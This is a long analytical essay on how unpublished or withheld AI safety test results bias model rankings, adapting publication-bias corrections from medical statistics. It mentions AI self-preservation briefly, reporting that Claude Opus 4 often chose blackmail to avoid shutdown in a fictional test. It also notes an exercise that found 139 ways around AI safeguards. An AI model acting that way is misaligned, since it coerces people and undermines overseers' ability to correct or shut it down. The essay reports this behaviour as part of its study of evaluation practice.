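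Technical failures can create the same ambiguity within a single test. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, usage limits and safety refusals among the causes of empty responses. On a test of harmful requests, a provider's filter may block the prompt before the model answers. That could be the safest possible outcome, but the model loses credit for it if the evaluator records the response as missing.

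Some results are missing for reasons unrelated to the developer. Reuel and colleagues expect results that never reached the repository they studied to differ systematically from those that did, but they don't model the difference. In one US exercise based on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Llama. The organisers never published the report. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that people familiar with the matter said this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

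A competitor may also hold the missing results. In one round of tests in August 2025, Meta sent competitors' chatbots more than 45,000 prompts, many of them written as if by children in crisis. The Decoder reports that the underlying documents don't show what Meta did with the data.

Security concerns are the hardest explanation for missing results to check, because the evidence for them may also be secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a partial solution for assessments by outside evaluators. Developers could ask evaluators to remove sensitive information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, and the evaluators would keep editorial control. Readers of such a report could treat a redaction as weaker evidence of a bad result than an unexplained blank.

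### Should silence count as bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued for assuming the worst about a seller who stays silent. To apply the argument to safety scores, suppose developers know their own scores, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can publish them or stay silent but can't lie.

1. If everyone stays silent, readers assume an average score of 50. Every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing.
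2. Readers now know that the silent developers are all below 50, and assume an average of 25. Everyone above 25 gains by publishing.
3. The assumed average falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

On this reasoning, hiding results doesn't work, and a ranking should treat each blank as the lowest possible score. In the altered table, D would get zero on T2 and T3 and come last. But A would also get zero on T1, where it would have scored 96.

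The argument holds only under conditions that published AI results often fail to meet. One is that publishing has no downside for the developer. If staff time, legal risk or help to attackers makes publishing as bad for the developer as losing 10 points, the process stops early. Developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and readers correctly assume that these developers average 10. A developer at 20 is indifferent, because publishing leaves it with 20 − 10 = 10, the same as staying silent.

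Readers must also know that the developer has a score to publish. Suppose that a share q of developers never ran the test, that their models are no better or worse on average, and that readers can't tell who they are. The process then stops at a score of

100 × √q / (1 + √q)

If half the developers never ran the test, the cutoff below which the others withhold their scores is about 41, because readers can't tell them apart from developers who have no score. About 71% of the silent developers never ran the test, and the correct guess for a silent developer's score is 41, far above zero. Even if only 10% never ran the test, the cutoff is 24. AI is closer to this version than to the original argument, since a real score table has many blanks coded "unknown".

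The third condition is that readers draw the inference. The additive fit omits it, because it fills each blank with a prediction based on the scores the developer did publish. A developer therefore gains by withholding any score that would fall below that prediction, which is how D reached second place.

Finally, readers should not treat a developer's silence as better than a rival's alarming result, because that removes the incentive to publish. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model often chose blackmail to avoid being shut down. Goldman reports that some people on social media said the results made them distrust the model and the company, and suggests that other developers might disclose less to avoid a similar backlash.

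Some evaluators reward disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broader set of tests and work with external testers. This gives companies a reason to publish. But the index grades companies' practices, and a company can be open about a model that does badly on safety tests.

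### Selection can work in both directions

Hiding bad results makes a model look safer than it is. Even if everyone reports honestly, a model can look less safe than it is because its developer tested it more carefully than rivals tested theirs.

Suppose two models each have 20 serious flaws. One developer's tests find 16 of them and the other's find four, and both developers publish everything they find. Ranking the models by reported flaws would put the more careful developer's model last, although the two models are equally safe and users of that model know far more about its risks.

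Incident reports have the same weakness. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such events. A company with no reported incidents may therefore have had none, missed them or kept them private. Counting incidents without knowing how thoroughly each company checked for them would penalise the most thorough companies.

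Results also depend on how a developer runs the test. If one developer removes a model's safeguards and spends weeks trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, while another spends a day testing only the protected version, the first will probably report worse results. If a table lists both results under the same test name, readers can mistake the difference in testing for a difference in safety. The additive fit can't correct for this, because its difficulty term is valid only if every model took an equally hard version of the test.

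Rewarding developers for how much they disclose can create a different distortion. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which an organisation satisfies formal metrics that do little to make its systems safer. A developer could publish dozens of easy safety results and omit the most important test. The analyst should therefore look at what else the developer tested, and how, before assuming a direction of bias from a blank cell.

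### What is known about AI developers

Developers have an obvious motive and the opportunity to withhold poor safety scores. There is much less evidence that they do so, and the best-known cases show something slightly different.

The testing of private variants on Chatbot Arena is well documented, but it involves votes on which answers people prefer. Launch announcements are selective too. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks in these announcements to tell a story of progress, putting marketing ahead of scientific comparison. This is evidence that developers choose what to highlight, but it doesn't show that they hide poor results.

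Late or missing reports are more relevant here. In 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major models more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, but Google released it without a report. The model card came weeks later, and one governance expert called it "meager". OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both cases are gaps in disclosure, but neither shows that the company suppressed a poor score.

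Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports bad safety results for a product that Meta had not released. A company that tests a product, finds it unsafe and doesn't release it may be using testing as intended. The results would matter to a ranking only if Meta had released the same system without disclosing them.

Companies also know more about their models' misbehaviour than they have made public. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes Axios describing the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. But unfinished investigations are different from withheld test scores, and both companies have published unflattering findings about their own models.

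No public study appears to have compared published AI safety test results with the full set, as Trinquart and colleagues did for antidepressants, so nobody outside the companies can say what share of poor scores goes unpublished or how much those scores would change a ranking. The antidepressant comparison was possible because one regulator held the results of all 74 trials. The nearest equivalents for AI are outside bodies that see some results before the public does. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such bodies, including national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). An institute with both private and published results could compare them for the models it has seen and, without revealing the scores, report how many ranks changed.

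## Correcting a ranking for selective reporting

An analyst who can't obtain the withheld results can still try to estimate how much their absence distorts a ranking. Medical statisticians mainly do this by giving extra weight to the kinds of results that are rarely published, modeling the results and their publication together, or extrapolating from small trials to large ones. Each method needs an assumption about why results are missing, and the published results can't confirm that assumption.

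### Weighting results by their chance of publication

Suppose model X and its rival Y have both taken 20 tests. X leads by 2 points on each of ten chat tests and trails by 6 on each of ten agent tests, so on average it trails by 2. Y's developer publishes every result, but X's developer publishes only eight chat results and two agent results. On the ten tests with published results for both models, X leads by an average of (8 × 2 − 2 × 6)/10 = 0.4 points, so a ranking based on those tests puts X first even though Y has the higher average across all 20.

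Inverse-probability weighting corrects this in three steps.

1. Estimate the chance of publication for each kind of result. Here it is 80% for chat tests and 20% for agent tests.
2. Weight each published result by 1 divided by its chance. A chat result gets 1.25 and an agent result gets 5, because it stands for itself and four missing ones.
3. Take the weighted average: (8 × 1.25 × 2 − 2 × 5 × 6)/20 = −2, which is the true figure.

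The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few results carry much of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective number of results, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), which is 6.4 here instead of 10. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), which deals with similar gaps in recommendation data, warns that the method adds variance and depends heavily on accurate estimates of the chance that each data point is observed.

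The method also assumes that, within each kind of test, the published results resemble the missing ones. If X's developer had published only X's two best agent results, X's weighted average would still be too high.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows that weighting can leave most of the selection bias in place. It measures how often a language model's written reasoning is faithful to how the model reaches its answer. The rate was 50.7% on all problems and about 58% on those the model answered correctly. Weighting the correctly answered problems by their number of steps lowered the estimate to 56.4%, or to 55.5% with a more flexible estimate of each problem's chance of being selected. This removed 23% to 34% of the gap.

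The weights can depend on a trial's result if a register lists the unpublished trials. Huang, Zhou and Hattori (2024), in *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis*, let a trial's chance of publication rise with its effect divided by its standard error. They set how steeply it rises so that the weighted published trials match totals from the register. For example, two published trials with chances of 50% and 25% would get weights of 2 and 4, and together represent 6 registered trials. The method requires the size of each unpublished trial from the register, but not its result.

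They tried this on 97 trials of two antidepressants, of which 69 had been published. Earlier researchers had recovered results for 22 of the 28 unpublished trials, which made it possible to check the method. The effects below are log odds ratios relative to placebo.

| | Paroxetine | Fluvoxamine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trials | 0.594 | 0.411 | 0.183 |
| Corrected, most flexible logistic version | 0.518 | 0.307 | 0.211 |
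| Published and recovered trials | 0.503 | 0.348 | 0.155 |

The correction brought the estimates for both drugs closer to those from the fuller data, but it made the gap between them, which matters for a ranking, less accurate. Other versions of the correction put fluvoxamine as low as 0.213, which was further off than the uncorrected estimate. The order never changed, because paroxetine was well ahead throughout.

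### Modelling scores and publication together

In 1979, the economist James Heckman proposed a selection model, which describes the results and their publication together. Applied to a score table, it has two equations:

score = predicted score + e

publish if c + u > 0

Here c summarises the visible reasons for publishing, u the hidden ones, and e is the score's departure from its prediction. The model assumes that e and u are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, hidden reasons for publishing have nothing to do with the score. If it is positive, published scores exceed their predictions by an average of

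ρ × σ × φ(c)/Φ(c)

where σ is the standard deviation of e, Φ(c) is the chance of publication and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c. With σ at 7 points and ρ at 0.6, the excess grows quickly as publication becomes rarer.

| Chance of publication | Average excess in published scores |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 3.4 points |
| 10% | 7.4 points |

To fit the model in two steps, the analyst first uses all the cells, filled and empty, to estimate each cell's chance of publication, then calculates φ(c)/Φ(c) for every published score and includes this ratio as an extra variable when estimating abilities. The ratio's coefficient is an estimate of ρσ, and multiplying the two gives the estimated effect of selection on each score.

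The table also shows that ordinary weighting can backfire, because the rarest results get the largest weights and are also the most exaggerated. In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) simulated data with a strong hidden link between results and selection. In the rarely sampled regions, intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 64.4% of the time without weighting and only 43.1% with it, even though the weights used the true chances of selection. With the two-step Heckman method, the figure was 88.9%.

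That success depended on a variable that affected selection but not the result. Without such a variable, the two-step method's coverage fell to 40.3%. A high score on a rarely published test might reflect selection, or the few developers that publish it might have better models. An analyst can tell these apart only if something unrelated to quality affects the chance of publication.

Howe also fitted the model without such a variable to Papers with Code, a public archive of benchmark results from research papers. In eight of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. Even the sign of the estimate varied among the other fits. It was 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe presents these results as a caution and suggests page limits and dataset release dates as variables that might help. Release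 dates seem risky for language models, because the answers to an older test may have leaked into the training data and raised the score.

John Copas and Jian Qing Shi adapted Heckman's model to medical trials in 2000. In their version, c = γ₀ + γ₁/s, where s is a trial's standard error. γ₀ controls the overall chance of publication, and γ₁ controls how much that chance rises with precision (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias*).

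Published trials alone barely determine these two numbers, because many combinations fit almost equally well. Copas and Shi therefore tried a range of values and reported how the answer changed. Each pair of values implies a number of unpublished trials. For example, if 20 published trials each had an 80% chance of publication, about 20 × 0.2/0.8 = 5 are missing. *Using clinical trial registries to inform Copas selection model for publication bias* (Huang, Komukai and colleagues, 2020) showed that all the model's parameters can be estimated from the data when a registry lists the unpublished trials and their sizes.

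*A fully Bayesian application of the Copas selection model for publication bias* (Mavridis, Sutton and colleagues, 2013) extended the Copas model to star-shaped networks such as that of the antidepressant trials. Its starting assumptions about selection came from outside data and expert opinion.

The correction can fail badly if it assumes the wrong selection mechanism. Almalik, Zhan and van den Heuvel (2020), in *Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias*, simulated sets of 30 trials with a true effect of −0.5 and hid about 30% of them. When they hid trials by Copas's own rule and the true effect was the same in every trial, the corrected estimate was off by less than 0.05 on average. When publication depended on the effect divided by its standard error, it was off by 0.46, which nearly doubled the apparent effect. Huang, Zhou and Hattori assume a rule of this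 second kind.

### Extrapolating to a perfectly precise trial

Regression on precision corrects for unpublished trials without modelling publication directly. Like a funnel plot, it relies on the tendency of small published trials to show larger effects than large ones when some trials are unpublished. The analyst fits a line relating effect to standard error and uses it to estimate the effect at a standard error of zero. If published trials with a standard error of 0.2 average an effect of 0.50, and those with 0.1 average 0.40, the estimate is 0.30.

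The regression works only if selection is the only reason small trials show larger effects. If small trials also recruited patients who responded better to treatment, the regression would remove a real difference.

### Two corrections checked against the full record

Trinquart and colleagues tried two corrections, a regression and a selection model, in a network meta-analysis of the published trials of all 12 antidepressants. They then compared the results with those from the FDA's full set of trials.

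Their selection model is simpler than Copas's. It gives each trial a propensity w to be published, which falls as the standard error rises, and sets the expected published effect equal to the true effect divided by w. If a trial has a propensity of 80%, the model therefore corrects a published effect of 0.50 to 0.40. Because they had few trials from which to estimate w, they began with a guess of about 80% for the most precise trials and 40% for the least precise.

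| Drug | Published | Selection model | Regression | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | 0.567 | 0.424 | 0.206 | 0.351 |
| Sertraline | 0.419 | 0.359 | 0.210 | 0.252 |
| Fluoxetine | 0.271 | 0.215 | 0.004 | 0.256 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.416 | 0.338 | 0.157 | 0.307 |

The selection model brought the average much closer to the truth. Its typical error for a single drug was 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the uncorrected estimates. The regression moved every estimate in the right direction but too far, with a typical error of 0.15. Its estimates were also very uncertain. For example, the one for mirtazapine had a standard deviation of 0.331, larger than the estimate itself.

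But a ranking depends on the differences between drugs, and an error that all 12 share doesn't affect those. The selection model cut the shared error by 72%, from 0.109 to 0.031. It cut the variation in the drugs' errors around their average by only 31%, from 0.061 to 0.042. With the regression, that variation was 0.046.

The order of the drugs therefore hardly improved. Ranking the drugs by estimated effect put 13 of the 66 pairs in the wrong order with the published data, 15 with the selection model and 11 with the regression. Many of these pairs are nearly tied, so the difference between 11 and 15 means little. Mirtazapine's chance of being the best drug fell from 30.3% with the published data to 21.9% with the selection model and 15.7% with the regression, still above the 7.3% found with the full data.

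### Assuming that bias works alike everywhere

Both corrections assume that biases are exchangeable, meaning that every drug's bias comes from the same distribution and no drug is known in advance to be more biased than another. Under this assumption, data from other drugs can help estimate the bias of a drug with few trials. The assumption also pulls that estimate towards a common value.

The selection model lowered each drug's effect by between 13% and 26%. In separate analyses of each drug, the effects from the full data were between 10% and 41% lower than the published effects. The correction was therefore too weak for the drugs with the most exaggerated effects and too strong for some of the others. Fluoxetine had no unpublished trials, but the regression still cut its effect by 99%, from 0.271 to 0.004.

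Trinquart and colleagues consider the assumption plausible for their data because every trial was sponsored by industry, compared a drug with placebo and was registered with the same agency. They warn that it may fail where selective reporting differs across a network, for example between older and newer trials.

Such differences are likely among AI developers. Suppose model P has a true average of 80 and its developer publishes everything, while model Q has a true average of 75 but its developer withholds enough poor results to raise its reported average to 85. A shared correction that removes the average bias subtracts 5 points from each. This leaves P at 75 and Q at 80, so the average of the two estimates is right but their order is still wrong. P also loses 5 points because Q's developer withheld results, so the correction doesn't reward P's developer for publishing everything.

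The obvious remedy is to estimate a separate bias for each developer. *A selection model to explore whether publication bias is more likely*, by Mavridis, Welton and colleagues, does part of this for medicine: it examines whether the bias differs between types of trial. But separate estimates need a lot of data. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, when there were few trials of each type, the simplest selection model generally performed best, even when it was wrong. Most AI developers publish few safety results, so an analyst may have to choose between a shared correction that is unfair and separate ones that are too unstable to use.

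### What carries over to AI tests

Regression on precision transfers badly to AI because whoever writes a test decides how many questions it has. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses a version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1,319 questions and a version of MMLU with 14,042. A model that scores 80% on both has a standard error of about 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU, regardless of who developed it. If the model did better than expected on GSM8K, a regression on precision could make skill at mathematics look like selective reporting.

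Other variables might predict publication better, although each could also be related to the score.

| Predictor | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some companies publish more than others | Their models may also differ in quality |
| Test category | Developers may report capability more often than safety | A model may be better at one than the other |
| Release date | A test may appear too late for a launch report | Answers to older tests may be in the training data |
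| Whether rivals report the test | Readers expect a comparison | Rivals may report it because they do well on it |

An analyst could use these variables to estimate each cell's chance of publication, after leaving out tests that don't apply to a model or didn't exist when the source appeared. This estimate would combine the chance that the developer ran the test with the chance that it then published the score. Weighting on these variables would correct for a developer neglecting agent tests, for example, but not for it withholding bad scores on them.

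Weighting also requires published results. If a developer publishes only one safety result in ten, that result has to stand for all ten. Weighting cannot recover the missing scores when a developer publishes none, as is the case for four of the seven models in the AI Index's safety table. A Heckman or Copas model could still estimate those scores, but the estimates would depend on how other developers' models scored and on the assumption that selection works the same way across developers.

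A public list of the tests each developer ran would help even without the scores. The method by Huang and colleagues requires only such a list and some known feature of each missing result. For AI, that feature could be test category instead of trial size, and an analyst could weight the published scores so that their totals match the full list's in each category. The weights would still depend on an assumed link between a score and its chance of publication, and they couldn't correct for a category in which a developer publishes nothing.

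Without such a list, the analyst can assume how strong the selection is. *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026) fits a model to the reported results, uses it to impute the unreported ones, and then reweights the imputed data for a chosen strength of selection. This method suits AI tables fairly well because they are usually missing scores for known models rather than whole unreported studies. But the analyst chooses the strength, typically by trying a range of values, so the method can't show which corrected ranking is right.

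No published study appears to apply any of these corrections to a ranking of AI models. Howe's analysis of Papers with Code comes closest, but most of its fits failed. The work on faithful reasoning corrects a rate within one kind of evaluation. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) uses regression on precision to check whether design choices, such as how a model encodes word order, affect benchmark scores. The corrected effects were small, and the paper notes that the method can't account for designs that nobody trained or reported.

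Yang and Chen calculate how much hidden selection a leaderboard lead could withstand, which doesn't require estimating what developers did. They chose not to correct the scores for hidden variants because neither the number of variants nor their similarity is public.

Trinquart and colleagues also advise against treating corrected estimates as definitive, and recommend using them to test how much a result depends on assuming no bias. For an AI ranking, that means publishing the uncorrected order alongside several corrected ones and stating the assumption behind each. If two models change places under a plausible correction, the analyst should mark their order as unsettled. Agreement between the corrections is weaker evidence for an order if they all assume that every developer is equally selective.

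## Testing how much unseen evidence would change the order

Sensitivity analysis is an alternative to choosing one corrected ranking. The analyst tries a range of assumptions about the unseen scores and reports which would change the order of the models. Readers can then judge whether those assumptions are plausible.

The altered version of the invented table is a good test because we know its hidden scores. D's developer published only the T1 score in that version, so the additive fit ranks D second, with an estimated mean of 79. D's true mean is 69, the lowest of the four models.

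### Worst-case bounds

The weakest useful assumption is that each unseen score lies somewhere on the 0–100 scale. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with this kind of agnostic analysis because it is the most credible. The analyst fills a model's empty cells with 0 to get its lowest possible mean, then with 100 to get its highest.

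| Model | Published scores | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81, 66 | 49.0 | 82.3 |
| B | 92, 77 | 56.3 | 89.7 |
| C | 88, 58 | 48.7 | 82.0 |
| D | 94 | 31.3 | 98.0 |

All four intervals overlap, so the published scores alone don't establish the order of any two models.

An interval's width is the share of results that are missing times the length of the scale, which gives 33.3 points for A, B and C and 66.7 for D. Adding questions to the published tests would not narrow the intervals. In the filtered BenchPress table, where coverage is 23.3%, the intervals would average about 77 points on a 100-point scale.

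The main objection to the method is that it produces such wide intervals. According to Manski, three statisticians suggested a similar analysis for surveys in 1954, and one of them, William Cochran, later played it down because the resulting errors were too large for it to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should accept that they can't draw strong conclusions when the intervals are wide.

The bounds can determine the order when few results are missing. Suppose one model averages 90 on all 20 tests, and another averages 70 on the 18 it has results for. Even with 100 on the other two, the second model would average only 73.

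### Adding assumptions one at a time

Many assumptions fall between assuming nothing and assuming that results are missing at random. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of such methods, therefore recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. The next table does this for the four models, and each row uses stronger assumptions than the one above.

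| Assumption about unseen scores | A | B | C | D | Order established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 49–82.3 | 56.3–89.7 | 48.7–82 | 31.3–98 | None |
| No model does better on a harder test | 76–82.3 | 56.3–82 | 68–78 | 31.3–94 | None |
| 0 to 15 points below prediction | 76–81 | 72–77 | 68–73 | 69–79 | A above C |
| 0 to 5 points below prediction | 79.3–81 | 75.3–77 | 71.3–73 | 75.7–79 | All pairs except B and D |
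| Exactly as predicted | 81 | 77 | 73 | 79 | A, D, B, C |

The first three assumptions are true in this example. The fourth is false, because D's unseen scores were 15 points lower than predicted. It wrongly implies that D is safer than C. The fifth also puts D above B.

Choosing one model doesn't require a full ranking. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. Under the third assumption, A's mean is at least 76 and no other model's exceeds 79, so someone who chooses A loses at most 3 points. The worst possible loss is 9 points for B, 12 for D and 13 for C. Under the first assumption, B has the smallest worst possible loss, but it is almost 42 points.

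### Tipping points

A tipping-point analysis lowers the unseen scores from their predicted values until two models change places. Medical researchers use it when patients drop out of a trial. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) describes the usual method, which shifts the predicted outcomes by a fixed amount, δ. The analyst can't determine δ from the data, so they repeat the calculation for a range of values.

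For the invented table, let δ be the number of points by which D's unseen scores fall short of prediction. Two of D's three scores are unseen, so its mean is

79 − 2δ/3

This reaches B's mean of 77 when δ is 3 and C's mean of 73 when δ is 9.

If every model's unseen scores fall short by δ, the other three models each lose δ/3 because each has one unseen score. D's disadvantage then grows only half as fast, so the tipping points double.

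| Whose unseen scores fall short | D drops below B at | D drops below C at |
|---|---|---|
| D's only | 3 points | 9 points |
| Every model's, equally | 6 points | 18 points |

Only D had a true shortfall, of 15 points. Applying that shortfall to D alone correctly ranks D last, but applying it to every model leaves D third. The analyst therefore has to consider which developers are selective as well as how low the hidden scores might be. Analysts of clinical trials face a similar choice, and *A monotone data augmentation algorithm for longitudinal data analysis via multivariate skew-t* (2019) notes that they can shift the outcomes of the experimental group alone or of both groups.

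The shortfalls can also differ. If D's is δ and the other models' is ε, D drops below C when

δ > 9 + ε/2

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) calls such a boundary a breakdown frontier. It separates the assumptions under which a conclusion holds from those under which it might not. At its true shortfall of 15 points, D stays last unless the other models' unseen scores fall short by 12 points or more.

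A could also lose first place. If its unseen T1 score is lower than the predicted 96 and all other predictions hold, D overtakes A at a shortfall of 6 points and B overtakes A at 12.

These calculations find where the estimated order reverses. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) also looks for the point at which a difference stops being statistically significant, which usually comes sooner. If each score has an error variance of 4, as in the earlier circuit example, D's 6-point lead over C has a standard error of 2.7. The lead stops being significant once D's unseen scores fall about 1 point short, while the order reverses at 9 points.

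### Choosing a range and reporting the result

A tipping point is useful only when the analyst compares it with plausible shortfalls. *Remiod* (2022), which introduces software for this kind of analysis, counts a trial's result as robust if the tipping point is large and clinically implausible. Analysts ranking AI models need to make a similar judgement about what developers might have withheld.

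The analyst should choose the range before seeing the tipping points, to avoid picking one that protects a favoured conclusion. *Framework for the Treatment And Reporting of Missing data in Observational Studies* (2020) recommends stating in the analysis plan how the analyst will obtain the values. In its example, where some smoking data were missing, the researchers consulted experts and fixed five values in advance, including a deliberately extreme one.

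For AI tests, the scatter of scores around their predictions gives a starting point. Suppose this scatter has a standard deviation of 7 points, roughly what BenchPress's errors imply, and a developer publishes only the best of three results, after adjusting for test difficulty. The two hidden scores will fall about 9 points short, on average, of a prediction based on the published one, and less than 18 points short in 95% of cases. Part of this shortfall arises because the published score is unusually high, so a model with only one or two published results needs a wider range.

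When an outside evaluator later runs tests that a developer had left blank, the analyst can check the earlier predictions directly against the new scores. A developer whose missing scores keep turning out 10 points below prediction should get a different range from one whose missing scores turn out as predicted.

With a range of 0 to 18 points for D alone, the report could give D's place like this:

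| Shortfall in D's unseen scores | Order |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 points | A, D, B, C |
| 3 to 9 points | A, B, D, C |
| More than 9 points | A, B, C, D |

D could rank second, third or fourth within the plausible range. The published ranking should show D's rank as unsettled and list the two scores that would settle it.

Each model in a large table could have its own shortfall, so the analysis needs some simplification. *Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025) warns that tipping-point analysis becomes difficult with several such quantities, and that the answer depends on what counts as a changed conclusion. One option is to use a single shortfall per developer and analyse only the comparisons that readers are likely to act on, such as which model comes first.

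### The Copas–Jackson bound

Reviewers of medical evidence often don't know how many trials are missing. In 2004, John Copas and Dan Jackson worked out the largest bias that unpublished trials could cause, given the share of trials that were published. Henmi, Copas and Eguchi (2006), in *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias*, state it as

|bias| ≤ σ̄ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

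Here p is the share published, and σ̄ is the sum of 1/σᵢ divided by the sum of 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of trial i's result around the average true effect. If every trial has the same standard deviation, σ̄ equals it. As before, φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

The bound assumes that results are normally distributed and that larger trials are, on average, at least as likely to be published as smaller ones. Unlike the selection models in the previous section, it doesn't assume a particular formula for selection. When all trials are equally precise, the worst case is that only the most favourable results get published. The bound then equals the average excess in Heckman's model with a correlation of 1 between scores and hidden reasons for publishing.

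Applied to AI tests with a standard deviation of 7 points, it gives these limits.

| Share of results published | Largest average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 5.6 points |
| 25% | 8.9 points |
| 10% | 12.3 points |

If one developer publishes half its results and a rival publishes everything, the first developer's model must lead by more than 5.6 points to stay ahead after subtracting the largest average bias.

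When nobody knows what share of trials were published, the analyst can ask how many missing trials would overturn a conclusion. Henmi and colleagues did this for 14 trials of a steroid treatment given before premature births, which together suggested that it reduced infant deaths by almost 40%. Under the original bound, nine unpublished trials would be enough to cast doubt on whether the treatment worked at all. A more careful calculation, which also allowed for the effect of selection on the confidence interval, raised the number to 13. For 37 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer, the number was 19, which they considered implausibly large.

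Sometimes the number of missing results is known. *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias* (Williamson and Gamble, 2007) applied the bound to trials that had probably measured an outcome without reporting it, much like AI tests coded "run but unpublished". In one set of cancer trials, five reported the outcome and four did not. Allowing for the largest bias shrank the estimated log odds ratio from −0.360 to −0.045, which is close to no effect.

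They also found that the bound can fail when there are few trials. In simulations with three small published trials and two suppressed ones, the bound usually overstated the bias. But in about one case in 40, the bias exceeded the bound by at least 0.23, compared with a typical bias of 0.35. The bound also fails for D. With one of D's three results published and a standard deviation of 7, the bound is 7.6 points, but D's estimated mean is 10 points too high. The bound limits the average bias over many cases, so a single published score can easily be off by more.

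### A wider bound from 2025

The assumption about larger trials can be wrong. A large trial of a harmful drug will probably give a clearly bad result, and its sponsor may be more likely to withhold that than an ambiguous result from a small trial. A developer could likewise withhold the result of a long, precise safety test that its model clearly fails.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, allow precision to make publication more likely when the true effect is on one side of a threshold and less likely when it is on the other. The resulting bound has no simple formula, so they search numerically for the selection pattern that causes the most bias. They then take the wider of this bound and the original one.

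They simulated 1,000 reviews in each of several settings and counted how often the actual bias exceeded each bound. The results below are for simulations with half the trials published.

| How trials were selected | Bias exceeded original bound | Bias exceeded wider bound |
|---|---|---|
| Copas's selection model, two settings | 3.7% and 1.0% | 0% and 0% |
| Effect divided by standard error, two settings | 93.8% and 69.3% | 1.9% and 0.1% |

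The original bound works well when its assumption holds but very badly when publication depends on something close to statistical significance. The wider bound is safer but less informative. In the second row's settings, it was typically 2.6 and 3.9 times as wide as the original. When only 10% of trials were published, the bias still exceeded the wider bound in 49.4% and 25.6% of those simulations.

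Both bounds also depend on an estimate of how much true effects vary between trials. Analysts usually make this estimate from the published results, so selection can distort it too, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example where developers withheld every score more than 5 points below prediction, the true standard deviation was 7, but the standard deviation of the published scores was only 5.2. Using 5.2, the original bound would allow for 2.1 points of bias, but the actual bias was 2.8. For AI tests, it is safer to try several larger standard deviations as well.

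A cruder check doesn't require estimating what share of studies was published. The analyst discards every study with a significant favourable result and combines the rest, as if favourable studies were infinitely more likely to be published. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* applied this check to 13 meta-analyses, and the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations. To compare two AI models this way, the analyst would drop the tests on which the leader is clearly ahead. If it still leads on the rest, hidden bad results are less likely to explain its position.

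### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Yang and Chen study private testing of the kind found on Chatbot Arena. They calculate how many hidden variants there would have to be before luck could reasonably explain a published lead. The number depends on how similar the variants are, so they report a curve.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Assume that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival, which is the case where luck is most likely to produce a false lead.
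2. Calculate the chance that the best of k variants would lead by at least the published margin.
3. Increase k until that chance exceeds 5%. The last value before it does is the number of variants the lead can withstand.

For step 2, let m be the published lead, measured in standard errors of one model's score. Let ρ be the correlation between two variants' scores and r the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. The chance is

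1 − average of Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))ᵏ

where the average is over G, the luck that all the variants share relative to the rival. G is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1 + ρ − 2r.

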